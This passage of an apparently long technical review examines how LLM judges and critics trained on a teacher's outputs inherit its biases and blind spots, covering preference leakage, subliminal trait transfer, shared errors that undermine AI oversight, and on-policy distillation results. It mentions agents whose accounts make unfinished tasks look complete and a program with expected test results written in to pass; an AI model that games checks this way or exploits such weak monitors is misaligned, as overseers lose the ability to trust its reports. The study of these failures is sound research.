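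With Mistral, the score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Every pair with a large score includes Gemini. Li and colleagues describe leakage as widespread, but these results could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and Gemini's differ. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share.

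The team then varied how the judge and the trainee were related, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral.

| How the small model learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| From the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| From the answers of a model that had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| From a model in the same series as the judge (GPT-4o, judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| From a model of the same company but another series (GPT-4o, judged by GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |
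| From the judge's choices between other models' answers | 5.2% |
| From four of the judge's answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

Leakage was almost as strong after a second generation of training, but much weaker when the judge was only related to the model that wrote the answers, rather than the same model. Smaller students showed more leakage. It was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths.

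The judges can't simply have recognised their trainees, because they did no better than guessing when asked to identify their trainees' answers. A small trained classifier, however, could tell the three trainees apart 82.4% of the time. The judges seem to be responding to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting features had about the same effect.

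Li and colleagues used human labels to check GPT-4's judgments of answer pairs in which one answer came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which had learned from the output of OpenAI models. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Warning GPT-4 about the bias did not reduce this gap (18.3), and neither did rewriting the answers (18.7). Correcting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a public leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes, which is a small effect in a small sample.

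#### When the judge is itself a student

Li and colleagues define this case but don't test it. In their second-generation experiment, the model that wrote the answers descended from the judge. Prometheus is a judge descended from GPT-4, and the question is whether it would favour an assistant trained on GPT-4's answers.

There is reason to expect students to inherit some bias, because GPT-4's writing style defined a 5 in Prometheus's training data. Distilled judges also seem to be more sensitive to style than GPT-4, and style carries much of the leakage. However, the weak leakage between related models suggests that a judge's preferences are fairly specific to it, so a student built on Llama-2 may acquire only some of them. Training on a model's choices also passed on much less than training on its answers. Auto-J should be at lower risk than Prometheus, because its training answers came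 from many models and its pairwise verdicts had to match human votes. Until someone measures this risk, a team comparing an assistant trained on GPT-4 output with one that wasn't would do well to avoid a judge distilled from GPT-4.

### Can a bias travel unseen?

Style is visible in the text, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass through data unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered the results. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. If verdicts and critiques worked the same way, inspecting the training data would not be enough to rule out an inherited bias.

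The effect depends on a shared starting point, however. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that takes a small step of size η towards the teacher's output changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any text moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it.

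The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because Δ then has no meaning for the student's weights. In the experiments, too, traits did not pass between models with different bases, except where the two shared a starting point. This makes hidden transfer unlikely for most of the judges described so far. GPT-4's students started from Llama, Vicuna or Mistral, and even a small and a large model of the same family normally start from different weights. Hidden transfer could matter for a team that builds its teacher and student from the same open model. For other teams, the biases to worry about are those that leave a visible pattern in the verdicts or the text.

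### Changing the teacher

If students inherit biases, different teachers should produce differently biased students. Zhou and colleagues provide a small test of this in the second half of their March 2026 study, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that resists bias. A teacher wrote reasoning for 100 examples of each kind of bias, and the student learned to imitate it. The student then practised on many pairs of answers in which a biased feature favoured the worse answer, and earned a reward for each correct verdict. The team repeated both stages with different teachers writing the reasoning.

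| Teacher in the first stage | Correct verdicts that turned wrong | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (verdicts without reasoning) | 14.3% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 14.1% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The untrained model lost 26.9% of its correct verdicts. Every version improved on this a great deal, and the choice of teacher made a difference of about three points. The first stage alone barely changed the bias (26.4%). The rewards alone reduced it to 12.7%, while the full process without the biased pairs reduced it only to 20.7%. The material the student practised on therefore mattered much more than the teacher it imitated.

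It is harder to say whether the students' biases follow their teachers'. Of the three teachers, Zhou and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. It lost 11.8% of its correct verdicts and its student lost 12.1%, but one similar pair is weak evidence, especially since the student was then trained with rewards. GPT-4o also had an advantage as a teacher, because it wrote many of the biased answers that the students practised on.

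All four students were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the unaltered ones, though an unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. In most of the altered pairs, the worse answer has the suspicious feature, so a judge that had learned to mark down long or confident answers would be more accurate on them. The students may have replaced some of their old bias with the opposite one. That would reduce their accuracy on ordinary questions, where a longer answer is sometimes better. Their accuracy on the unaltered pairs stayed about level with the untrained model's 71.8%, so any such loss was small there.

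### Removing the bias at the source

A simpler way to protect a student is to reduce the bias in the teacher's verdicts before training. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues tested two methods that need only a prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B, using 500 examples of each of seven kinds of bias. One method warns the judge about a particular bias before it judges. The other has the judge give its verdict, check it for signs of the bias and reconsider.

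Reconsidering improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. The largest gain was in Gemma's accuracy on pairs with a wordy wrong answer, which rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. Invented citations were the hardest case. With an ordinary prompt, Gemma was right on only 51.0% of those pairs and GPT-OSS-120B on 71.2%. Here the warning worked better than reconsidering and raised their accuracy to 74.8% and 82.8%. Claude had got 106 of these pairs wrong, and it corrected 62 of them when warned but only 28 when it reconsidered. When reconsidering, it often noticed that the citation was fake but still decided that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

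Yin and colleagues compared these methods with an 8B critic that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect four kinds of bias. On three kinds outside its training data, the critic's advice made the judge worse in five of nine cases. They present this as a failure to generalise, though the five losses were small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and the critic helped all three judges on invented citations. The critic did worse on answer order, which was in its training data. Its advice there made all three judges less consistent, and Gemma fell from 83.7% to 60.4%, so narrow training data can't fully explain the critic's failures.

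These results matter for distillation because Anugraha and colleagues already used GPT-OSS-120B as a teacher for their multilingual judges. A team could warn such a teacher about fake citations while it writes the training verdicts and leave the warning out of the student's input, as Li and colleagues did with Auto-J's criteria. The warning would then add computation only when the teacher writes the data, not every time the student judges. Yin and colleagues trained no students, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would carry over. In the three test sets they built themselves, as in Zhou and colleagues' pairs, the biased feature always belongs to the wrong answer, so a judge that was generally suspicious of citations or confident wording would score well.

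### More robust than what?

Introductions to distillation often say that students inherit their teachers' biases. Singh and colleagues, who studied how judges age, remark that fine-tuned judges are more robust to common biases. Both claims can be true because they rest on different comparisons.

Fine-tuned judges often look more robust than untrained models of the same size. Auto-J was far more consistent than Llama-2-Chat. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Selene, a judge that another developer built from Llama-3.1-8B, lost 23.9% of its correct verdicts to bias, while Llama-3.1-8B itself lost 31.6%. But when the pairs changed, Selene's accuracy fell by 14.4 points, from 75.2% to 60.8%, and Llama's fell by 14.3. The two models had practically the same tilt, and Selene's advantage came from less noise, as the argument at the start of this section predicts for training on many examples.

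The fine-tuned judges in these tests were less robust than large general models, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that current fine-tuning encourages judges to rely on superficial features. Their table can't establish this, because JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 also started from older and weaker base models than most of their rivals. The exception to the judges' lower robustness was answer order, where the 33B JudgeLM gave more consistent verdicts than GPT-4, helped by training data that included copies of examples with the answers reversed.

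To show that a student inherited its teacher's biases, researchers need to have both models judge the same altered pairs and check whether the same pairs mislead them both. None of the bias tests described here did that.

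## Do students miss the same errors as their teachers?

They probably do to a large extent, but none of the studies described here compares a distilled critic's misses with its teacher's. Studies of language models in general have found a large overlap in their mistakes, even between models from different companies, so a student could share most of its teacher's misses without having learned them from the teacher.

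A blind spot is a kind of error that a critic regularly fails to notice. A bias, such as the preference for long answers described above, tilts verdicts for a reason unrelated to quality. A tester can expose that bias by making an answer longer and seeing whether the score changes, but this test does not expose a blind spot. A critic that doesn't know what causes the seasons will accept the false explanation that they come from Earth's changing distance from the sun, whether the answer is long or short.

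### Why average accuracy hides a blind spot

Suppose testers plant 100 errors in good answers, and the teacher misses 20 of them and the student 30. If the misses were independent, the student would miss 30% of the teacher's 20, which is 6. Suppose the testers find that 18 errors got past both:

| | Student finds it | Student misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher finds it | 68 | 12 | 80 |
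| Teacher misses it | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The student misses 90% of the errors the teacher missed (18 of 20) and 15% of the rest (12 of 80). Its detection rate is 70% whether both models miss the same 6 errors or the same 18, so average detection rates don't show the overlap. The overlap matters to a team that uses both models to look for errors. Together they find 94 errors if both miss the same 6, but 82 if both miss the same 18, which is only two more than the teacher finds alone.

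Error consistency expresses the overlap as one number. It applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to whether each model was right or wrong:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. In the example, c_obs is 0.86 and c_exp is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so k = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63. If the two models shared 6 errors, k would be 0.

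Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own measure, CAPA, replaces c_obs with the average over all questions of

Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Suppose each model gives 0.4 to the right answer. If both give the remaining 0.6 to the same wrong option, the sum is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If they choose different wrong options, it is only 0.16. The same distinction applies to critics, because one may say nothing about an error while another blames the wrong sentence.

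### How a teacher's silence becomes a lesson

The student lowers its loss by reproducing the teacher's critiques, so a critique that leaves out an error trains the student to leave it out too.

A student trained to imitate a teacher can catch an error more reliably than the teacher if the teacher usually catches it, and less reliably if the teacher usually misses it. Suppose 1,000 training answers contain a wrong unit of measurement. If the teacher points it out in 700 of them, apparently at random, the student learns to give that remark a probability of about 0.7. A student that always writes its most probable text will then mention the wrong unit nearly every time. If the teacher points it out in only 300, the same student will almost never mention it.

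Some of a teacher's blind spots never enter the data this way. If no training answer contains a wrong unit, for example, the student keeps whatever skill its base model had at catching wrong units. In the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 inserted the flaws itself, so the risk comes from its accidental mistakes, especially in the reference answers.

A student may also avoid some of its teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels written by models of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. They also trained a copy of each student on the true labels to measure what it was capable of. On test items where the supervisor was wrong and this copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not simply copied its supervisor's errors. The student also relied on its own prior knowledge more often on new items than on the training items.

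This is encouraging, but the student in this experiment was stronger than its teacher. A distilled critic normally has a stronger teacher, so it has less knowledge of its own to fall back on. The supervisors also supplied only labels, and the training method gave weight to the student's own confidence. A written critique that explains why a wrong answer is right might be more persuasive than a wrong label, or it might give a knowledgeable student more to disagree with. We can't tell which from this experiment.

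### What human checking can repair

Discarding bad records helps only if the teacher sometimes notices the error. Suppose it mentions an error in 200 of 1,000 records and overlooks it in the other 800. A filter like Auto-J's, which drops verdicts that contradict a human vote, might remove 320 of the 800. The share of records that mention the error then rises from 20% to 29% (200 of 680). If the teacher had overlooked the error every time, the filter would leave fewer records, but none would mention it.

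The filter also misses oversights that don't change the verdict. If a critique overlooks a small error in the better of two answers, that answer should still win, so the verdict still matches the vote and the incomplete critique stays in the data.

Revision can fix more because a reviewer can add a missing remark, as human reviewers did with GPT-4-turbo's drafts for *CriticEval*. Lan and colleagues gave the model the correct answers for maths and code because critiques of those tasks were especially difficult during annotation. A known answer can reveal an error that both the teacher and the reviewer would otherwise miss. They did not train a student on the revised critiques, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that a student would benefit.

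Sun and colleagues used a committee of judges to label OS-Shepherd's training data because a single judge would have passed on its own biases. But a committee can catch an error only if some of its members notice it, and the team's own figures show that judges miss many of the same errors.

### How often unrelated models fail together

Sun and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of their 27 general judges. It averaged 0.731 for judges from the same model family and 0.709 for judges from different families, so sharing a family added very little agreement.

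These figures cover all verdicts, right and wrong, so they don't directly show how often two judges err together. That can be estimated from the average accuracy of the 27 judges, which was about 84%. If two judges of that accuracy made independent errors, both would be wrong on 2.6% of recordings, and their kappa would be about 0.46. A kappa of 0.709 implies that they agree on about 85% of recordings and are both wrong on about 9%. So when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong more than half the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. This estimate is rough because it treats all the judges as equally accurate and equally likely to call a run a success.

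Most of the shared errors consist of accepting an unfinished task as a success. This accounts for two thirds of all the judges' mistakes and is the most common mistake of every judge. The judges seem to trust the agent's account too much. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the input changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7%. In one recording, the command that the task required never appears on the screen, but the agent's account makes the run look complete.

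Adding more judges barely helped. A majority vote of the top three scored about a point higher than the best single judge. The team also found that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of recordings, and concluded that the right verdict is almost always available but voting fails to select it. The 99% figure is weak evidence for this because there are only two possible verdicts, success or fail. The most lenient judge accepted 99.8% of the real successes and the strictest caught 92.2% of the failures, so at least one of those two would be right about 95% of the time, even if neither could identify the difficult recordings.

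#### Wrong answers to exam questions

Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easier to see, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Prometheus) looks at how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
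|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models descended from a common model can be near-copies of each other. Two Llama models, one a vision model based on the other's text-only line, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Outsiders therefore can't always tell which models are independent.

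In their regression, the factors that best predicted overlap differed between the two datasets. On HELM, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, while either model's accuracy added only about 1.4. In both datasets, the overlap was higher still when both models were accurate. Using CAPA on 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found more overlap among more accurate models, even though they compared each model only with those from other developers.

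The comparison with random choice exaggerates how closely the models are linked, because some wrong options are more popular than others. Suppose 75% of the models that get a question wrong choose one option, while 15% and 10% choose the other two. Two models that err independently would give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of the time, which matches the HELM figure. Such popular wrong options seem to be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

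Voting did not help there either. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The weaker models in the group explain part of that gap, but 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by voting if their errors were independent.

#### What shared errors do to a judge

A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will accept the wrong answer. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, every judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

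Goel and colleagues found that when models judged free-text answers without a reference, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own. The pattern appeared across nine judges and 39 models, and it remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

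A distilled critic that misses the same errors as its teacher would miss them when it grades the teacher's answers. It would also miss them when it grades assistants trained on those answers, to the extent that the assistants had learned the same mistakes.

### Tests with planted errors

Exam questions test whether a model knows an answer, but not whether it can notice a mistake in someone else's text. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this second ability directly. GPT-4-turbo answered 500 prompts and then introduced specified kinds of errors into its own answers, for example by replacing Poland with London, getting a sum wrong, ignoring a required format or using 2πr instead of πr². People checked every altered answer. The set has 1,884 answers with errors in 22 categories and 516 with harmless changes, such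 as a paraphrase. Without the harmless changes, a judge that lowered its score after any change would look perfect.

The five models tested, all widely used as judges in 2024, missed the damage more than half the time on average. They also had trouble with spelling and grammar mistakes. As in the earlier experiments, the judges did better when they had a reference answer.

Judges sometimes described an error in their explanation but left the score unchanged. A student could learn this from its teacher, so a test of inherited blind spots has to count errors missed in the critique separately from errors missed in the score.

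The design would suit a comparison of the errors that teacher and student miss, because the testers know where every error is. The published averages aren't enough for this, since two judges that each miss half of the errors may miss the same half or opposite halves. GPT-4-turbo wrote all the errors on request, and these may be easier for GPT-4 and its students to recognise than the mistakes GPT-4-turbo makes unknowingly.

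### A copy as a second reader

The most extreme case of a student is an exact copy of its teacher. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) effectively tested this case by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to critique its own verdicts. The model wrote ten separate judgments of each of 350 JudgeBench pairs, then read all ten and gave a final verdict. Prompting it to explain the topic first, as if teaching a beginner, raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 74.0%. A majority vote of the ten judgments reached 77.7%, and the final verdicts reached 78.6%.

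Morandi sorted the 75 remaining errors by hand into four groups of about equal size. In one group, a longer or more polished answer won despite being wrong. In another, one of two programs had the expected test results written into it, and the judge, which read the code without running it, missed this. In both groups, all ten judgments contained the same mistake and the critic did not correct it.

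The critic's failure on these 75 pairs is partly due to selection, because they are the ones it got wrong. Morandi doesn't report how many length-biased verdicts the critic corrected. The agreement among all ten judgments is better evidence, because it suggests a weakness that repeated attempts will not fix.

The critic did help where the ten judgments had split. It overruled the majority on 24 pairs and was right on 18 of them. That should have produced a net gain of 12 pairs, but the reported totals differ by only three. A critic from the same model can thus correct some occasional errors, but not those the model makes consistently. By the same reasoning, a student that imitates its teacher more faithfully is less useful for checking the teacher's work. The study covers one judge model and one benchmark.

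### Are the errors simply hard?

Two models can miss the same errors because those errors are hard to see, with nothing passing from one to the other. In the earlier example, suppose 20 of the 100 planted errors are hard and 80 are easy. The teacher misses 16 of the hard ones and 4 of the easy ones. The student misses 18 hard ones and 12 easy ones. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap is

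20 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 15

So difficulty alone could account for 15 of the 18 shared misses, and only three would be left for the training to explain.

Some evidence favours this explanation. Every judge's accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points on Sun and colleagues' hard set, which consisted mostly of runs on which human annotators had disagreed. People and models from many companies evidently found the same runs difficult. Lan and colleagues had annotators classify the errors in answers as obvious, complex or subtle. Subtle errors made up 9% of the errors in poor answers and 48% of those in good answers, and the models' critiques were weakest on the good answers.

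Goel and colleagues considered the same objection and found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions. They called the analysis preliminary and ran it to explain why stronger models make more similar mistakes. It doesn't show how much of the overlap between any two models comes from difficulty.

A different teacher would help if the student learned its misses from its teacher, but would achieve little if the errors are hard for every current model. In that case, the critic would need a known answer or a way to run the code. Telling these explanations apart requires an unrelated model that is as accurate as the student. If that model shared 15 of the teacher's 20 misses and the student shared 18, training might explain only the three extra shared misses. With only 20 misses to compare, a gap of three could easily be chance. With 1,000 planted errors and the same proportions,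 the gap would be about four standard errors.

OS-Shepherd comes closest to allowing a comparison of student and teacher errors. Its written reasoning came by default from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed 76 of the 198 failed runs in the hard set, while the finished 9B student missed 84. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 32 of the same runs, and the largest possible overlap is 76. Sun and colleagues did not report the actual overlap. They released the recordings and the student, so anyone with access to Gemini 3.1 Pro could count the shared misses, then repeat the count for comparison with a judge of similar accuracy that took no part in the labelling.

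## What changes when the teacher corrects the student's own critiques?

The student gets corrections for its own mistakes, which critiques written by the teacher can't provide. In 2026, researchers used this approach to train judges that scored two to four points higher on average than similar judges trained only with rewards for correct verdicts. None of the researchers tested whether the students adopted their teachers' biases.

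### Why the teacher's text is not enough

In ordinary fine-tuning, the student only practises continuing text that the teacher wrote, but when it works alone, it has to continue its own. Suppose the teacher's critique of the seasons answer says "The explanation is wrong", but the student writes "The explanation is right". The teacher never made that mistake, so the training doesn't show the student how to continue after it. The student will probably defend the claim for the rest of the critique and then give too high a score.

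### How one correction works

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which reduces this build-up of errors, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. It repeats four steps:

1. The student reads the question and the answer, then writes a critique and a verdict.
2. The teacher reads the same input followed by the student's text. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token.
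3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer together, and the student writes new critiques.

The loss for one critique of T tokens is

L(θ) = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

where pₜ(v) is the student's probability for token v at position t and qₜ(v) is the teacher's. Both depend on the input and on what the student has written so far. The inner sum is the KL divergence, with the student's probabilities as the weights. Researchers call this version reverse KL, and the version weighted by the teacher's probabilities forward KL.

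Ordinary fine-tuning instead computes the loss on text the teacher wrote, and uses only the token the teacher chose at each position. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that these are separate choices, because a student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own text.

Suppose the student has written "The explanation is" and only three words can follow. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes each word's logit, the number the model converts into a probability.

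| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log (teacher / student) | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 | +0.70 | +0.60 |
| unclear | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The loss at this position is 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.30 × 1.10 + 0.10 × 0.69 = 1.23. The push on a word under reverse KL is the student's probability for that word times the difference between its log ratio and the average, −1.23. The push under forward KL is the teacher's probability minus the student's.

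Most teams compare only the word the student wrote, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). If the student wrote "right", it gets a penalty of 2.48 for that word. The teacher then also scores the words that follow "right", a situation that never comes up in the teacher's own critiques.

The teacher's guidance may be poor in such situations. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists unreliable guidance on student-written text among the method's failures. Once a critique has called the explanation right, praise and a high score may well be the teacher's most likely continuation. Part of the remedy is to compare the two models on a set of words to which the teacher assigns high probability, not just on the word the student wrote. Combined with the paper's other changes, this improved results by 19.8% over the standard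 method.

### Why the method favours open-weight teachers

Prometheus and Auto-J needed only GPT-4's text, so a closed teacher was enough. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for words the student wrote. A team can get these by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines, but not from a closed service that returns only text.

The teacher and the student also have to split text into the same tokens, or the program can't match their probabilities. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families.

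*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works around closed teachers by training a second model to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, then using that model's score as the student's reward. But the score covers the whole response, so it doesn't show where a critique went wrong. It also rewards whatever is typical of the teacher, which for a critic would include the teacher's phrasing.

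### RM-OPD: three specialists teach one judge

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to judges that write a critique and then choose between two answers. They wanted one judge for maths, code and safety. Training on one of these can make a judge worse at another. When they trained a 7B model on maths alone, its accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, but its accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 71.9% to 68.9%.

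The teachers were three specialists, one for each subject, trained from the same 7B model by rewarding correct verdicts. The student started from that 7B model as it was before this training, so it was as large as its teachers. The data contained 74,086 pairs of answers, split almost equally among the subjects. The student wrote eight critiques of each pair, and the specialist for that subject scored every token. The student was never shown which answer was correct.

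Two additions helped. The team gave each subject equal weight in the loss, because maths critiques are long and made up 63% of the tokens. Without this step, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and hardly changed on maths. The team also put written criteria in the teachers' prompts but not in the student's, much as Li and colleagues had done with Auto-J. Under the maths criteria, for example, the teacher must solve the problem itself before comparing the answers.

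The table shows average accuracy on 16 parts of eight benchmarks, for students built on two different base models.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.31% | 63.08% |
| One judge, rewards on all three subjects | 71.45% | 72.72% |
| RM-OPD student | 75.41% | 76.06% |
| Three specialists, each on its own subject | 77.41% | 75.11% |

The fairest comparison is with the judge trained with rewards on the same mixed data, which the student beat by 4.0 and 3.3 points. The best published 7B judge in the comparison was RISE-Judge at 74.12%, but it was trained on different data. The gains were small outside the three subjects. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the DeepSeek-based student scored 60.98%, up from 59.43% before training.

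Su and colleagues emphasise that the student can surpass its teachers. With the DeepSeek model, it did so on average, but only because of its safety results. On the 12 benchmark parts they analysed more closely, it led the specialists by 2.2 points on safety and trailed slightly on maths and code. The criteria probably explain its higher average. They raised the student's average on those parts by 1.7 points to 79.5%, so without them it would have been about 77.8%, below the specialists' 79.1%. The student surpassed a weaker version of its teachers, because the specialists had the criteria when they taught but not when they took the benchmarks.

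The experiment also has no student trained on the specialists' written critiques, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from correcting the student's own text. *Z-Reward* (2026) made that comparison with a 27B teacher and a 9B student. On-policy distillation beat supervised fine-tuning, but the student still performed well below its teacher.

In one RM-OPD example, two programs are meant to multiply the odd digits of a number and return 0 if there are none. One program wrongly returns 0 for the number 1. The judge trained on mixed rewards missed this bug and preferred that program because it was shorter. The RM-OPD student found the bug by working through the case and reached the right verdict, but its reasoning also included the claim that the same program handles 11 correctly, which is false because the product is again 1.

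### Learning from a hint at selected positions

A teacher doesn't have to be a different model. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used one model in both roles. The data, a cleaned version of HelpSteer3-Preference, contains pairs of answers with a person's choice and one or two sentences explaining it. The teacher is the model with that explanation in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. The student writes a judgment, and the loss pulls its probabilities towards those the model gives when it has the explanation. (In practice, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.)

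The explanation matters most where the judge sets its criteria. In 102 judgments, the words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

#### Which positions they kept

At each position, the team measured how the explanation changed the model's uncertainty:

ΔH = H(without the explanation) − H(with the explanation)

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token. In one example, the explanation praised an answer for what it "correctly includes". The student spread its probability over several criteria, while the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97. The student's entropy was therefore higher, and ΔH was positive. In another example, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as a criterion for a story. The explanation stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher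 spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". The teacher's entropy was therefore higher, and ΔH was negative.

Hong and colleagues trained only on the 30% of positions with the lowest ΔH. They reasoned that the student memorises a word if the teacher strongly favours it, but learns the underlying idea if the teacher gives weight to several suitable words. Judges trained on these positions used a wider range of criteria afterwards.

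#### What the selection gained

The table gives the average of two benchmark scores, for RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct verdicts | 76.14% | 80.31% |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 77.70% | 80.17% |
| Self-distillation, the 30% with the lowest ΔH | 79.04% | 82.50% |
| Self-distillation, the 30% with the highest ΔH | 78.35% | 79.23% |
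| Self-distillation, a random 30% | 77.80% | 79.55% |

With the 30B model, only the team's selection beat training on all positions. With the 4B model, training on just the 30% of positions left out of that selection also beat it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those positions teach memorisation. The team tried no share higher than 70%, and they compared shares on the same benchmarks they used for the headline results, so those results may slightly overstate the advantage.

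Training on the teacher's corrections worked better than training with rewards on some tasks but not others. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the 30B judge scored 80.5% with corrections and 74.1% with rewards. On RewardBench 2's factuality questions, it scored 79.2% with corrections and 71.8% with rewards. The judge trained with rewards scored higher on RewardBench 2's maths questions, which have one right answer, by 87.4% to 84.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, given only a prompt, averaged 84.50% across the two benchmarks, two points above the best student.

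The better judge also picked better creative writing. Each judge chose the best of eight pieces in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference answers. The better judge's winners beat the references 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those picked by the judge trained with rewards.

With this design, a closed model can also help by writing the hint while an open model supplies the probabilities. Hong and colleagues tried this with rubrics from Claude Opus 4.8, which were almost eight times as long as the human explanations. The 4B judge averaged 77.65% with the rubrics, below the 79.04% it reached with the human explanations.

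### Keeping one rubric from affecting another

Self-distillation can also make a judge more consistent. If a judge checks an answer against ten rubrics in one pass, its verdict on one rubric can depend on the other nine. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. In one example, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when that was the only rubric, and 2 when it was one of three. Checking each rubric separately avoids the problem but takes ten runs.

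The paper's method, SARA, has the student assess all the rubrics together. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, then computes probabilities for each part of the critique with only the matching rubric in its prompt. The loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to assess each rubric as if it were the only one.

The table compares the judges before and after this training. The first two result columns show how often the joint verdict matched the separate one on scientific questions (ResearchQA) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The last column shows how often the joint verdicts on HealthBench matched GPT-4.1's.

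| Judge | ResearchQA | HealthBench | Match with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.4% → 91.4% | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
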